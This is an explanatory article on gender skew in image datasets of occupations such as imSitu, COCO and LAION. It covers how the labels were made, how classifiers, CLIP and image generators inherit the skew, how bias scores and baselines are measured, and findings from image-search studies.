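# Gender bias in image datasets of occupations and its effect on trained models

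## Image datasets, labels and the models trained on them

Gender bias in image datasets of occupations is the uneven pairing of women and men with particular jobs and activities in the images that developers use to train AI systems. For example, a dataset may show nurses mostly as women and mechanics mostly as men. The topic also covers the models trained on these datasets, which identify what a photograph shows, match photographs with text, or generate pictures from written requests. Researchers want to know how much of the imbalance a model learns from its data and whether the model amplifies it.

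A recurring example is a photograph of a woman in hospital scrubs. She may be a nurse or a doctor, and the picture doesn't show which. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) use pictures like this to explain how a model's errors can build up. During training, a model gets only the pixels and a label. If the label is "nurse", training makes the model more likely to answer "nurse" for similar pictures, and just as much so if the woman is a surgeon. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a photo-tagging program that keeps tagging female doctors as nurses. Users post their photos with those tags, and the developer later collects the posts to train the next version.

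### imSitu

The hospital pictures in *Data Feedback Loops* come from imSitu, a dataset that Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi (2016) introduced in *Situation Recognition*. It sorts pictures by activity, not by occupation. Its task, situation recognition, is to name the activity in a picture and who or what fills each role in it. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) hosts the dataset, which has 504 verbs, 126,102 images and three annotations per image, according to AI2's *About imSitu*.

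The roles come from FrameNet, a lexicon that lists, for each verb, the parts that people and things can play in the action. Yatskar and colleagues began with 9,683 candidate verbs. Their annotators judged 1,053 of these recognisable in a picture ("presuming" was one they rejected), and 580 remained after a search for example photographs. The team then entered phrases containing each verb into Google Image Search and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed the activity. On average, only 6.6% of the search results did. The team dropped verbs that became too expensive to sift, which left 504, with 200 to 400 images each. None of these steps set a target for how many women or men should appear.

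Three workers filled in a table for each remaining picture. A worker saw a definition of the verb, a sentence laying out its roles and a few finished examples, and chose a noun for each role from WordNet, a dictionary database that offered about 80,000 possible values. The paper prints this table for one picture of cooking (people and models fill in the same form):

| Role | Noun |
|---|---|
| Agent (who is cooking) | woman |
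| Food | vegetable |
| Container | pan |
| Heat source | oven |
| Tool | spoon |
| Place | kitchen |

Workers had to leave a row blank if they could not reasonably infer the answer from the picture. At least two of the three workers chose the same noun in 76.8% of rows. Much of the disagreement was about the place, for which "desk", "office" and "inside" can all be right.

The agent row is the one that matters for gender. The formal definition of the task gives each role exactly one noun, so a worker looking at the woman in scrubs can enter "woman" or "nurse" but not both. The instructions asked for the most specific noun, and for the most relevant one where several applied, but this doesn't settle the choice because neither "woman" nor "nurse" is a more specific term for the other. In the printed examples, some agents are a man, a woman or a boy, while others are a vet, a barber or a soldier.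 The slides in which Yatskar and colleagues presented the work include a jockey falling off a horse, and nothing in that image's table records the jockey's gender.

Counts of gender in imSitu can miss people whom workers labelled by job title. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measures gender from the agent entry alone, by comparing how often "man" and "woman" appear there for each verb, so a male cook entered as "chef" counts towards neither. If workers use job titles more often for men in professional kitchens than for women at home, the count for cooking misses those men and overstates the share of women. Each picture has three annotations, which reduces the problem a little, because one worker may write "nurse" and another "woman". Even so, imSitu is a much better source on the gender split in activities such as cooking and driving than in jobs such as nursing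 and medicine.

### COCO and LAION

For COCO (Common Objects in Context), Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) gathered 328,000 photographs, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched for pairs such as "dog + car" to get cluttered everyday scenes instead of single objects in the middle of the frame. Workers then marked and outlined 91 kinds of object that a four-year-old would recognise. One of these categories is "person", which is not divided by gender. COCO also has full-sentence captions, which can mention both a person's gender and their occupation, such as "woman" and "nurse".

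Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, added five independent captions to most images, more than a million in all. Writers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without using proper names or guessing what happened before or after. They decided for themselves whether a person's gender or job was an important part.

Zhao and colleagues turned these captions into gender labels. If any of a picture's five captions contained "man" or "woman", the picture took that label, but they dropped pictures whose captions contained both words. With five writers, at least one is quite likely to use a gender word. Chen and colleagues model word choice by assuming that each writer independently uses a word with the same probability *p* when the thing is in the picture. The probability that at least one of *k* writers uses it is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,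 which is 83% for *p* = 0.3 and five writers. The drawback of this labelling rule is that one writer's impression can determine the label of a picture that the other four described as showing "a person" or "a doctor".

The first stage of labelling COCO took about 20,000 hours of work, which is impractical for billions of pictures, so the LAION datasets use text that is already on the web. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) extracted images with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt-text is a description that a page's author can attach to an image for screen readers and search engines, or for when the image fails to load. The team removed duplicates, tiny files and texts of under five characters, then kept only pairs whose image and text had a similarity score of at least 0.3, computed with CLIP, a model explained at the end of this section. This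 left about 400 million pairs. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar filter to 50 billion pairs and kept 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text.

Nobody checked these image-text pairs one by one. The alt-text for a photo of a woman in scrubs might be "nurse", her name and title, or "our friendly team". A hospital's web page may state her job correctly even when the picture alone doesn't reveal it, while a blogger using a stock photo may have guessed. The CLIP filter could add gender bias too. CLIP also learned from web pairs, so if it rates "nurse" as a better match for women than for men, the filter is more likely to remove pictures of male nurses. Schuhmann and colleagues warn in *LAION-5B* that the data could amplify social bias in models, and they advise against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation.

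### Perceived gender

The labels in these datasets record perceived gender, which an annotator or a classifier assigns from appearance without input from the person pictured. The label may differ from the person's own gender identity. *VisoGender* (2023), a dataset for testing whether models match pronouns to people fairly, lists facial features, stereotypical clothing, hair and other signals as the cues its annotators used. According to *REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in visual datasets, an image is no basis for inferring gender identity or sex assigned at birth.

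Most counts use only two gender categories, which leaves out non-binary people, and adding a third category does not fix this. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) gave annotators the options "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown", and omitted "non-binary" because a picture cannot show a person's gender identity. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023) points out that captions also rarely include non-binary terms, and that they reflect their writers' perceptions.

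Perceived gender is arguably the right thing to measure when testing whether a model links nurses with women, since the model is also limited to appearances. It would be the wrong basis for a claim about how many women work in a hospital. There is also a risk of circularity, because work clothes are the main evidence for the occupation and clothing is a gender cue, a feature from which people and models guess gender.

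*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to label nearly 200 million people in that dataset as "female", "male", "mixed" (several people in one box) or "unclear". In a check against human annotators on 648 images, the classifier never confused female with male. But it sometimes assigned a gender based on the clothes of a person mostly hidden from view, where the humans chose "unclear". A skew measured with such labels can therefore partly reflect the stereotype being studied. The classifier's 97.2% accuracy on test images is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had chosen images on which other models agreed. It scored 95% and 90% on two outside datasets with two gender labels, and the researchers suspect labelling errors in the dataset with the lower score.

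### How the models learn from labels

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. It turns the picture into a long list of numbers and computes from them a score *s* for every label. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. With only two labels on the list, it is:

$$p(\text{nurse}) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{nurse}}}}{e^{s_{\text{nurse}}} + e^{s_{\text{doctor}}}}$$

Training adjusts the model's internal weights in small steps to make the recorded labels of the training examples more probable. Suppose the trained model gives a photo of a woman in scrubs a score of 1.1 for "nurse" and 0.4 for "doctor", which correspond to probabilities of about two thirds and one third. Under majority-label prediction, or argmax, the system reports only the most probable label, "nurse", and its output omits the one-third probability of "doctor". Under sampling prediction, it would report each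 label as often as its estimated probability. Over many ambiguous images, the two methods produce very different results.

The imSitu model scores a whole table at once. It multiplies a score for the verb by a score for each combination of verb, role and noun, so evidence of cooking also affects its prediction of who the agent is. In the version that Zhao and colleagues used, each score has the form $e^{w \cdot f + b}$, where *f* is the list of numbers describing the picture, and *w* and *b* are learned in training. The constant *b* does not depend on the picture. It allows the model to fill in a spatula that is hard to see, because spatulas are common in cooking, and to fill in "woman" for the same reason. The model was weak by present standards. In the original tests, its top prediction for the verb was right for 32.3% of images.

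CLIP classifies images without a fixed list of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns images into points in a mathematical space, and a second does the same for texts. Each training step takes 32,768 pairs and adjusts both networks to bring each image closer to its own text and move it further from the other 32,767. To classify a new image, a user writes candidate descriptions, such as "a nurse" and "a doctor", and picks the one closest to the image. No step uses gender labels, but training favours any visual feature that helps match an image to its text. If texts about nurses accompany women more often than texts about doctors do, apparent gender helps the model make that match.

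Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's image-text pairs through 500,000 search queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each. This limit stops common words from crowding out rare ones, but it doesn't balance who appears in the pictures for a given word. OpenAI kept the dataset private, so most outside versions of CLIP are trained on LAION, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. Much of the work comparing training data with models therefore uses LAION.

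A text-to-image generator goes from text to picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the method behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. Training compresses an image, adds random noise to it and has a network estimate that noise with the caption as a guide. The quantity to minimise is the average squared error:

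$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of it, $z_t$ the noisy compressed image at noise level *t*, and $\tau_\theta(y)$ the caption *y* in numerical form. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, following the user's prompt. Rombach and colleagues trained their text-to-image model on LAION-400M, and Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B. A prompt like "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but the picture usually has to show somebody, so the gender shown depends on what the model learned from pictures with similar captions.

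Newer generators depend less on alt-text. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, to write a detailed paragraph about each training picture. They found that the choice of captioning model had a substantial effect on the generator. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes keeping web text that fits its image well, rewriting text with a middling CLIP score and replacing the rest. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that the generator inherits the captioning model's mistakes, such as miscounted objects and invented attributes. The generator could presumably also inherit a wrong guess about a person's occupation.

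Training on long captions can make an image generator worse at handling short prompts. In one experiment by Zeng and colleagues, a generator trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on a benchmark of short prompts, and 0.73 once a language model had expanded each prompt into a paragraph. This kind of rewriting can add a gender to a request for "a doctor" before the generator receives it. Outsiders can rarely trace these effects in the strongest systems because, as Zeng and colleagues note, even developers who release a leading model's weights often keep its training data private.

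## What counts as a gender skew, and where it has been found

To measure how a dataset pairs gender with an activity, Zhao and colleagues use a bias score. Of the pictures of an activity labelled "man" or "woman", it is the share with one of those labels. For cooking, the score towards men is:

$$b(\text{cooking}, \text{man}) = \frac{c(\text{cooking}, \text{man})}{c(\text{cooking}, \text{man}) + c(\text{cooking}, \text{woman})}$$

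Here *c* is the number of pictures with that activity and that label. In the imSitu training data the result is 0.33, so the score towards women is 0.67. The formula also works for occupations and objects, for example to find the share of women among pictures of nurses or pictures with a fork.

The scores are easy to misread when put into words. Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that cooking is "over 33% more likely" to involve women than men. The 33% is the gap in percentage points between the two shares, which amounts to two women for every man. They also describe an average score of 0.707 as roughly three to one, but it is about 2.4 to one.

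### Reference points

A share of 67% is a skew only relative to a reference point. Zhao and colleagues use equal numbers of men and women, so a score above 0.5 for either gender is a skew towards it. Studies of occupations often use the gender shares in the real workforce instead. A trained model can also be compared with its training data. If its output has the same share of women as its training pictures, the model has added no skew of its own, however skewed the pictures were.

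The choice of baseline can reverse the direction of a skew. In *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, a Pew Research Center study, Lam, Wojcik and colleagues (2018) estimated that women were 9% of the people in Google's image results for plumbers and 2% of plumbers in the United States. The images therefore skew heavily towards men when compared with an equal split, but towards women when compared with the workforce.

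The share of women in "the workforce" can also depend on who is counted. Women made up 10% of the people in Lam and colleagues' results for "chief executive". That is well below the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 28% for all US chief executives, but about twice the 4.8% for Fortune 500 chief executives. Someone who types "chief executive" into a search engine may have either group in mind. Choosing a comparison group is even harder for activities. The workforce for cooking could be paid cooks or everyone who makes dinner, and these groups probably have quite different shares of women.

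People also disagree about whether the workforce is the right standard. Some favour it for accuracy, since a person who searches for plumbers presumably wants to see plumbers as they are, and equal numbers of women and men would give a false idea of the trade. Others object that the workforce is partly a product of unequal treatment and of beliefs about which jobs suit whom. Pictures that match it can help sustain those beliefs and discourage people from jobs in which they rarely see anyone like themselves.

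Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, describe three policies a search engine could follow: exaggerate the stereotype, match the gender ratio of the workforce, or move towards equal numbers of men and women. They don't pick one, but two of their experiments give some idea of the benefits and drawbacks.

In the first experiment, participants saw eight pictures of an occupation, chose one for an imaginary business presentation and rated the whole set. The researchers varied the number of women in each set. Participants tended to choose a picture of the gender that was more common in the occupation, and for male-dominated jobs they gave higher ratings to sets with more men. A search engine that switched to showing equal numbers of men and women might therefore seem worse to its users, at least at first.

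The second experiment tested whether pictures change beliefs. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation, then two weeks later saw a manipulated set of pictures and estimated again. The second estimate rose by about 0.7 points for every ten percentage points of women added to the pictures, so going from 10% women to 50% would raise the average estimate by about 3 points. This effect is small, but it came from a single look at eight pictures. Kay and colleagues suggest that years of exposure could have a larger effect, though their experiment doesn't test this. They draw on cultivation theory, which holds that portrayals in the media gradually shape what people believe about the world.

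All of this concerns how a collection of pictures should represent a group, and it matters much less for a system that labels individuals. If a photo-tagging program labels a surgeon as a nurse, the tag is wrong regardless of what share of surgeons are women.

### Women among nurses, and nurses among women

The bias score gives the share of women among the nurses. A model that has to label a woman in scrubs depends on a different number, the share of nurses among the women. These can be far apart, as in this invented set of 400 pictures:

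| | Women | Men | Total | Share who are women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 200 | 20 | 220 | 91% |
| Doctors | 100 | 80 | 180 | 56% |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 | 75% |
| Share who are nurses | 67% | 20% | 55% | |

Relative to equal numbers, the pictures of both nurses and doctors skew towards women. But two thirds of the women are nurses, compared with a fifth of the men. If the pictures of nurses and doctors differed only in gender, the best guess would be "nurse" for a woman and "doctor" for a man, even though most of the doctors are women.

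Bayes' rule connects the two shares:

$$P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{woman}) = \frac{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{nurse}) \times P(\text{nurse})}{P(\text{woman})} = \frac{0.91 \times 0.55}{0.75} \approx 0.67$$

*P*(nurse) is the share of all pictures that show nurses, which a bias score does not measure. Suppose the developer doubles the number of doctors but keeps the same proportion of women among them. Women are still 91% of the nurses and 56% of the doctors, but now only half of the women are nurses. A published bias score for "nurse" is therefore not enough to work out what a model should guess about a woman in scrubs.

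The odds ratio avoids this problem because it measures how strongly gender and occupation are associated, separately from how common each is. In the table, a woman's odds of being a nurse are 2 to 1 and a man's are 1 to 4, so the odds ratio is 8. Comparing the occupations gives the same result, since the ratio of women to men is 10 to 1 among nurses and 5 to 4 among doctors, and 10 divided by 1.25 is 8. Doubling the number of both female and male doctors leaves the odds ratio at 8.

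The overall mix of a collection also matters. In the invented set, women are 56% of the doctors but 75% of everyone pictured, so they are underrepresented among the doctors relative to the collection as a whole.

### Counts in imSitu and COCO

Zhao and colleagues removed imSitu verbs that describe things people rarely do, such as "wagging", which left 212 of the 504 verbs and about 60,000 pictures. Of the remaining verbs, 64.6% lean towards men, with an average score of 0.707. Shopping, washing and microwaving lean towards women, while driving, shooting and coaching lean heavily towards men. "Tuning" has a score of 0.878 towards men. "Serving" is much closer to even, at 0.402 towards men.

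The 64.6% figure includes every verb above one half, even one at 51%. The share of verbs that score at least 0.7 towards one gender or the other, 46.95%, may better indicate how lopsided the dataset is. Chance is unlikely to explain many of these scores. If 100 of imSitu's roughly 150 training pictures for a verb have a "man" or "woman" label, the score of a truly even verb would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and 0.7 is 20 points from even.

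For COCO, Zhao and colleagues counted objects using gender labels taken from the captions. They kept the 66 kinds of object that appear at least 100 times with a man or a woman in the training data, and 86.6% of these lean towards men. The average lean is 0.65, smaller than in imSitu, but 37.9% of the objects score at least 0.7 towards men. Snowboards, tennis rackets, boats, keyboards and computer mice lean towards men, while knives, forks and spoons lean more towards women.

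COCO's 86.6% may simply reflect a collection with more men in it, because the bias score treats equal numbers of men and women as neutral. If 65% of the gendered pictures in a collection show men, an object with no connection to gender will score about 0.65 towards men, so most objects would lean male even without stereotyped pairings. Differences between objects are better evidence of stereotyping. In the same collection, a fork that scored 0.5 would appear with women more often than objects generally do, although the bias score would count it as even.

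Neither set of counts measures occupations directly. Driving and coaching can be jobs, but a person with a tennis racket is usually playing for fun. Still, the numbers of men and women are far from equal in both of these standard datasets, and the skews often follow familiar stereotypes. Models trained on the two datasets predicted even stronger skews for many verbs and objects.

### Occupations in image search

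Much of the direct evidence on occupations comes from image search. A skew in search results can pass into training datasets built from them, such as imSitu, whose images came from Google Image Search.

Kay and colleagues compared Google's image results with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They selected 96 occupations with a natural search term, leaving out those people usually refer to with gendered words, such as "tailor" and "seamstress". In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 results for each occupation, and three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image. They then had to drop more than half of the occupations, which left 45 for the final comparison. The results for "hairdresser" showed clients as well as hairdressers, those for "dishwasher" were mostly machines, and those for "firefighter" included dark silhouettes that some workers labelled as male.

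Kay and colleagues considered asking the workers whether the person in a picture had the occupation in question. They decided against it because the workers would in effect have been judging whether someone of that gender could do the job, and their own stereotypes could have affected the answer. Anyone labelling the woman in scrubs faces the same difficulty.

Women appeared somewhat less often than their share of the workforce would suggest. For an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, the fitted model gives 0.77 women for every man in the pictures, or just under 44% women (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%). Kay and colleagues round the estimate to 45%.

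They also looked for exaggeration, meaning that a job with 75% men would have more than 75% men in its pictures. A model that included exaggeration fitted the data slightly better than one that didn't, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). If both effects are real, they add up in male-dominated occupations and make women even scarcer in the pictures. In female-dominated occupations they roughly cancel, so the share of women in the pictures is close to their share of the workforce.

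Counting women and men misses differences in how the pictures show them. Many of the women in the results for "construction worker" were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly didn't do the job. A dataset that reached equal numbers by including such pictures would still misrepresent women in construction. To look for differences like this across occupations, Kay and colleagues had people rate the top pictures of women and of men for each one. Pictures of the less common gender tended to get lower ratings for looking professional and competent, and higher ratings for looking inappropriate. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from the pictures and how much from the raters' own prejudices.

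Lam and colleagues repeated the exercise in the summer of 2018 with 105 occupations and over 10,000 pictures. Women were 40% of the people in the pictures and 46% of the workers. The two percentages are not perfectly comparable, because large occupations count for more in the workforce figure, while every occupation supplied a similar number of pictures. Women were underrepresented in 57% of the jobs and overrepresented in 42%. In the ten jobs with the largest shortfalls, women's share of the pictures was on average 33 percentage points below their share of the workers. In the other jobs where they were underrepresented, the average gap was 12 points.

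They found that one gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of actual jobs, but made up at least 80% of the people in only 21% of the search results. By that measure the pictures were less segregated than the workforce, which seems to contradict the idea that image search exaggerates gender skew.

However, Lam and colleagues used a classifier to label gender, and its errors could produce much of this effect. In a check on faces from the search results, it labelled about 10% of the men as women. At that rate, results showing only men would be recorded as 10% women. The study reported 9% women for plumbers and 11% for machinists, so these pictures may contain almost no women. The overall figure of 40% is less affected, because mislabelled men and mislabelled women roughly offset each other when the numbers are closer to even. The error rate may also differ between occupations, because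 many of the mistakes involved small, blurred or partly hidden faces. Overall, the study is weak evidence against exaggeration.

Two later studies seem to disagree about whether Google's results have improved. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, searched again for Kay and colleagues' 96 occupations in December 2019 and report that the share of women rose from 37% in the older results to 45%. *An Image of Society* (2021) compares search results with the 2020 workforce and finds little improvement since Kay and colleagues' study. It reports that women make up 42% of the results for a field whose workforce is 50% women.

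The results probably differ mainly because they measure different things. The increase from 37% to 45% is in the raw share of women, unadjusted for the workforce. The 42% is an estimate for an evenly split occupation, so it should be compared with Kay and colleagues' estimate of just under 44%, which is practically the same. The increase may also be smaller than it looks. Celis and Keswani's workers labelled 26% of all the pictures as female and 35% as male, and left the rest without a gender. Women therefore make up 43% of the pictures given a gender, rather than 45%, perhaps because the higher figure is an average over occupations.

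Celis and Keswani also counted pictures that go against the stereotype, showing women in occupations where most workers are men, or men in occupations where most are women. Their share rose from 21% to 30%. The researchers consider 30% low, and it is low compared with an equal split. It would not be low compared with the workforce if the less common gender held about 30% of the jobs in a typical occupation on the list.

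These results are mostly American. In Britain, LSE's *How well do Google image results represent reality* (2015) compares image results for broad groups of occupations with census data. For most groups, the images leaned towards the gender that was in the majority in the census, but not closely enough to represent society accurately. The results for administrative and secretarial occupations were clearly wrong.

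Searches for job titles also provide only limited evidence about images in general. *Perceptions in Pixels* criticises earlier research for relying on hand-selected queries, such as "doctor" and "engineer". A training set may also include pictures of doctors from news stories or hospital staff pages, and the share of women in those pictures may differ from the share in the top 100 results for "doctor".

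### Images compared with text

In the largest of these studies, *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) looked beyond occupations. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google images for each of the 3,495 words for kinds of people in WordNet, from "physicist" to "neighbour". Software cropped the images closely around the faces, and three people labelled the perceived gender of each face. Cropping reduces the risk of circular results from annotators judging gender by work clothes, although hair and accessories could still influence them. The results were similar without cropping.

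They scored each category of images from −1 (all faces female) to 1 (all faces male). For text, they used a model trained on more than 100 billion words of Google News, which gives each word a position based on the words that appear near it. Categories that tend to appear near words such as "she" and "woman" score closer to −1, and those near "he" and "man" score closer to 1. The image and text scores had a moderate correlation of 0.5 over 2,986 categories. But the image scores were more extreme in both directions and leaned further towards men overall, averaging 0.14 against 0.03 for text.

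The comparison of strength between images and text depends partly on the scales. An image score of 0.5 means three men for every woman. The text scores don't correspond to a ratio like this, because Guilbeault and colleagues stretched them until the most female and most male words reached −1 and 1, but they report that other ways of scaling the text gave the same result. One would also expect a stronger skew in images, because a sentence can mention a doctor without revealing the doctor's gender, while a photograph of the doctor nearly always provides gender cues. This matters for training on image-text pairs, since a gender-neutral caption can come with a picture that shows gender.

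Guilbeault and colleagues matched 685 occupations with official US workforce figures for 2019. The average gender score was 0.15 for images, 0.08 for the workforce and 0 for text, where 0 is an even balance and positive scores are skewed male. In an average occupation, women were about 42.5% of the faces and 46% of the workers, a gap of 3.5 points. On these averages, the images were more male than the workforce, and the text was more female by a similar amount.

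One experiment avoided the problem of scales by having annotators label images and text in the same way. The experiment had 423 participants. Each person in one group searched Google Images for 22 occupations and uploaded a picture of each. Those in a second group did the same with Google News, but uploaded descriptions, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants then rated which gender they associated with each occupation.

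The pictures were more strongly gendered than the descriptions, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect on beliefs was smaller. People who had searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 stronger than those of either other group, and the group that read text did not differ from the control group. The difference was larger for "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 after text and −0.62 after pictures.

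Personal blogs were the most common source of the images, followed by business, news and stock-photo websites. Guilbeault and colleagues think that bloggers' choices and audiences' preferences contribute to the bias, so it may not all come from Google's ranking. That would fit Kay and colleagues' finding that participants tended to choose the stereotypical picture for their presentation. A dataset collected directly from web pages, without a search engine, could then have much the same skew.

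*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women appeared younger than men in the same occupations across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb and other sources. Census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the US workforce. Counting women and men would miss this skew, because a collection of doctors with equal numbers of each could still consist largely of young women and older men.

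### Measured shares for nurses and doctors

In a separate part of their study, Lam and colleagues searched for translated job titles in 18 countries. Women made up 84% of the people in Japanese results for "nurse" and 80% in British ones. The researchers did not have matching workforce data for all the countries, so they could not determine whether these shares were too high or too low. Search wording can also affect the results. For Italian, the translators recommended the feminine word for "nurse" as the more common one, and a feminine word may well bring up more women.

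*Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington press release on Kay and colleagues' study, gives a figure of 86% women for nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) in the United States. The shares of women in the pictures and in the workforce were within five percentage points of each other. This fits the pattern in which pictures of female-dominated occupations show close to the real share of women.

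None of these percentages is the share of nurses among women in medical clothing. Image-search studies are badly suited to measuring that share because researchers collect about 100 pictures per job title, however common the job is, and so set the ratio of nurses to doctors themselves. Measuring it requires a dataset that provides both the occupation and the perceived gender of the same people. imSitu is a poor candidate because it labels the agent as either "nurse" or "woman", not both. The gender labels for LAION-400M are more promising because they can be combined with captions that mention occupations.

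The best-known number for nurses and doctors in this field comes from a thought experiment by Taori and Hashimoto, which they call a toy example. They ask the reader to imagine pictures of female healthcare workers that could each show a nurse or a doctor, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. They did not count the nurses and doctors in imSitu, but they illustrate the example with photographs from it, so the ratio is easy to mistake for a statistic about that dataset.

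## When the picture does not show the occupation or the gender

The nurse-or-doctor thought experiment depends on ambiguous images, meaning images without enough evidence to determine the requested label. Whether an image is ambiguous depends on the label. A photograph of a woman in scrubs is good evidence that she works in healthcare, but not that she is a nurse.

Sometimes the occupation isn't visible because people in different jobs dress alike. For *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023), Howard, Madasu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of people in 260 occupations. They had trouble telling the medical professions apart, because paediatricians, audiologists and others all looked like generic doctors in coats or scrubs. Accountants, attorneys and mathematicians, all in formal clothes, were also hard to distinguish. Each of these pictures was labelled with the job title from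 its prompt, but a viewer couldn't have worked out the title from the picture. Real photographs may contain more clues, such as equipment, so generated pictures could overstate the problem.

In other pictures the gender isn't visible, as with a snowboarder in a helmet and goggles. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, had workers label the perceived gender of 28,315 people in COCO, after leaving out anyone very small in the picture. Even so, the result was "unsure" for 26.6% of them. Contradictory labels were most common for children, people with obscured faces and people who don't fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair.

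A label can also be based on information from outside the picture, such as a hospital's caption, the photographer's account or a badge that is unreadable in the photo. Such a label may well be correct, which makes it useful for counting the female doctors in a dataset. It is less useful for training a classifier, because if nothing in the pixels separates the doctors from the nurses, the model can only use features that happen to correlate with the label, including gender. Outside information is also often missing. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), much of the text attached to photos in a large Flickr dataset seems to consist of file names or camera settings.

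### How annotators fill the gap

*Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) examines a collection of over 30,000 photographs with five crowdsourced descriptions each. Some descriptions include details that the photo doesn't show, although researchers had assumed that people who knew nothing about a photo's context would describe only what was visible. One photo shows a blond woman and a bald man with crossed arms, looking at each other. Only one of the five writers kept to what was visible. The other four added things they couldn't have seen, such as a boss scolding a worker or a manager discussing job performance. Two of the five descriptions clearly present the woman as the subordinate, and none presents her as the boss.

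Van Miltenburg calls these additions unwarranted inferences and sorts them into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relationship, and status or occupation. In one example of the last kind, a writer called a man in a workshop a graphics designer. The categories come from browsing part of the dataset, so there is no estimate of how common each kind is. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, found unwarranted inferences in Dutch and German descriptions too. Writers in both languages often assumed that a woman with an infant was its mother. The task design may encourage such inferences, since workers who fear rejection for a vague description have a reason to add detail.

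Caption writers also guess gender. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) shows a COCO picture of a motorcyclist doing a wheelie. The rider's gender can't be made out, but three of the five captions say "man", while the other two say "person". For a snowboarder whose gender was just as unclear, two writers chose a female word and two chose a male one.

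*Men Also Like Shopping* uses the usual rule for getting gender labels from COCO captions, which counts the motorcyclist as a man but leaves out the snowboarder because the captions contain both "man" and "woman". The rule therefore keeps only the guesses on which caption writers agree, and they are presumably most likely to agree when they share a stereotype. It can also remove pictures in which the gender is clear. Bhargava found one of a woman with a surfboard whom two writers called a man, so the count loses an example of a woman surfing.

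*REVISE* tries to measure the guessing. It treats gender as unlikely to be identifiable if a person covers fewer than 1,000 pixels or if face-detection software finds no face. Of the images with such a person, 77% had a male label in COCO and 69% in Open Images, a Google dataset of about 9 million pictures. The ratio of male to female labels was 1.2 for shopping and dining scenes, 2.9 for sports fields and parks, and 4.5 for outdoor transport.

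*REVISE* concludes that annotators seem to default to "male" when they can't identify someone's gender. The numbers are consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence than they look. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) reports that men outnumber women by roughly three to one in COCO pictures with caption-based gender labels. About 75% of all such pictures therefore have a male label, which is close to the 77% for people whose gender can't be identified. In a large sample of Open Images, 65% of the people with a gender label were originally labelled male. Many of the unidentifiable people may also be men, and some may be identifiable, since a woman in a dress can be recognisable from behind. The share labelled male could also vary between scenes because the share of men does.

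Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky compared caption-based gender labels with labels they collected from workers for 5,413 COCO images. The two agreed for 66.3% of the images and contradicted each other for only 1.4%, so captions are very reliable about gender when it is visible. For the remaining 32.3%, the workers' labels did not support a single gender, for instance because the person was too small or the picture showed both women and men.

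### Why a good guess can still distort the data

Annotators' guesses about gender can badly distort the association between gender and occupation even if most of the guesses are right. For example, if most motorcyclists are men, "man" is a sensible label for a single rider in a helmet, but giving every such rider that label would overstate the association between men and motorcycling.

In the invented set of 400 pictures from the previous section, 200 of the 300 women are nurses and 80 of the 100 men are doctors. If they all wear the same scrubs, an annotator may have only gender to go on. Calling every woman a nurse and every man a doctor would label 280 pictures (70%) correctly, and no other rule based on gender alone does better. But all 100 female doctors would be recorded as nurses. Women's recorded share of the doctors would fall from 56% to zero, and the odds ratio would rise from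 8 to infinity. A model that predicts the majority label for each gender has the same effect.

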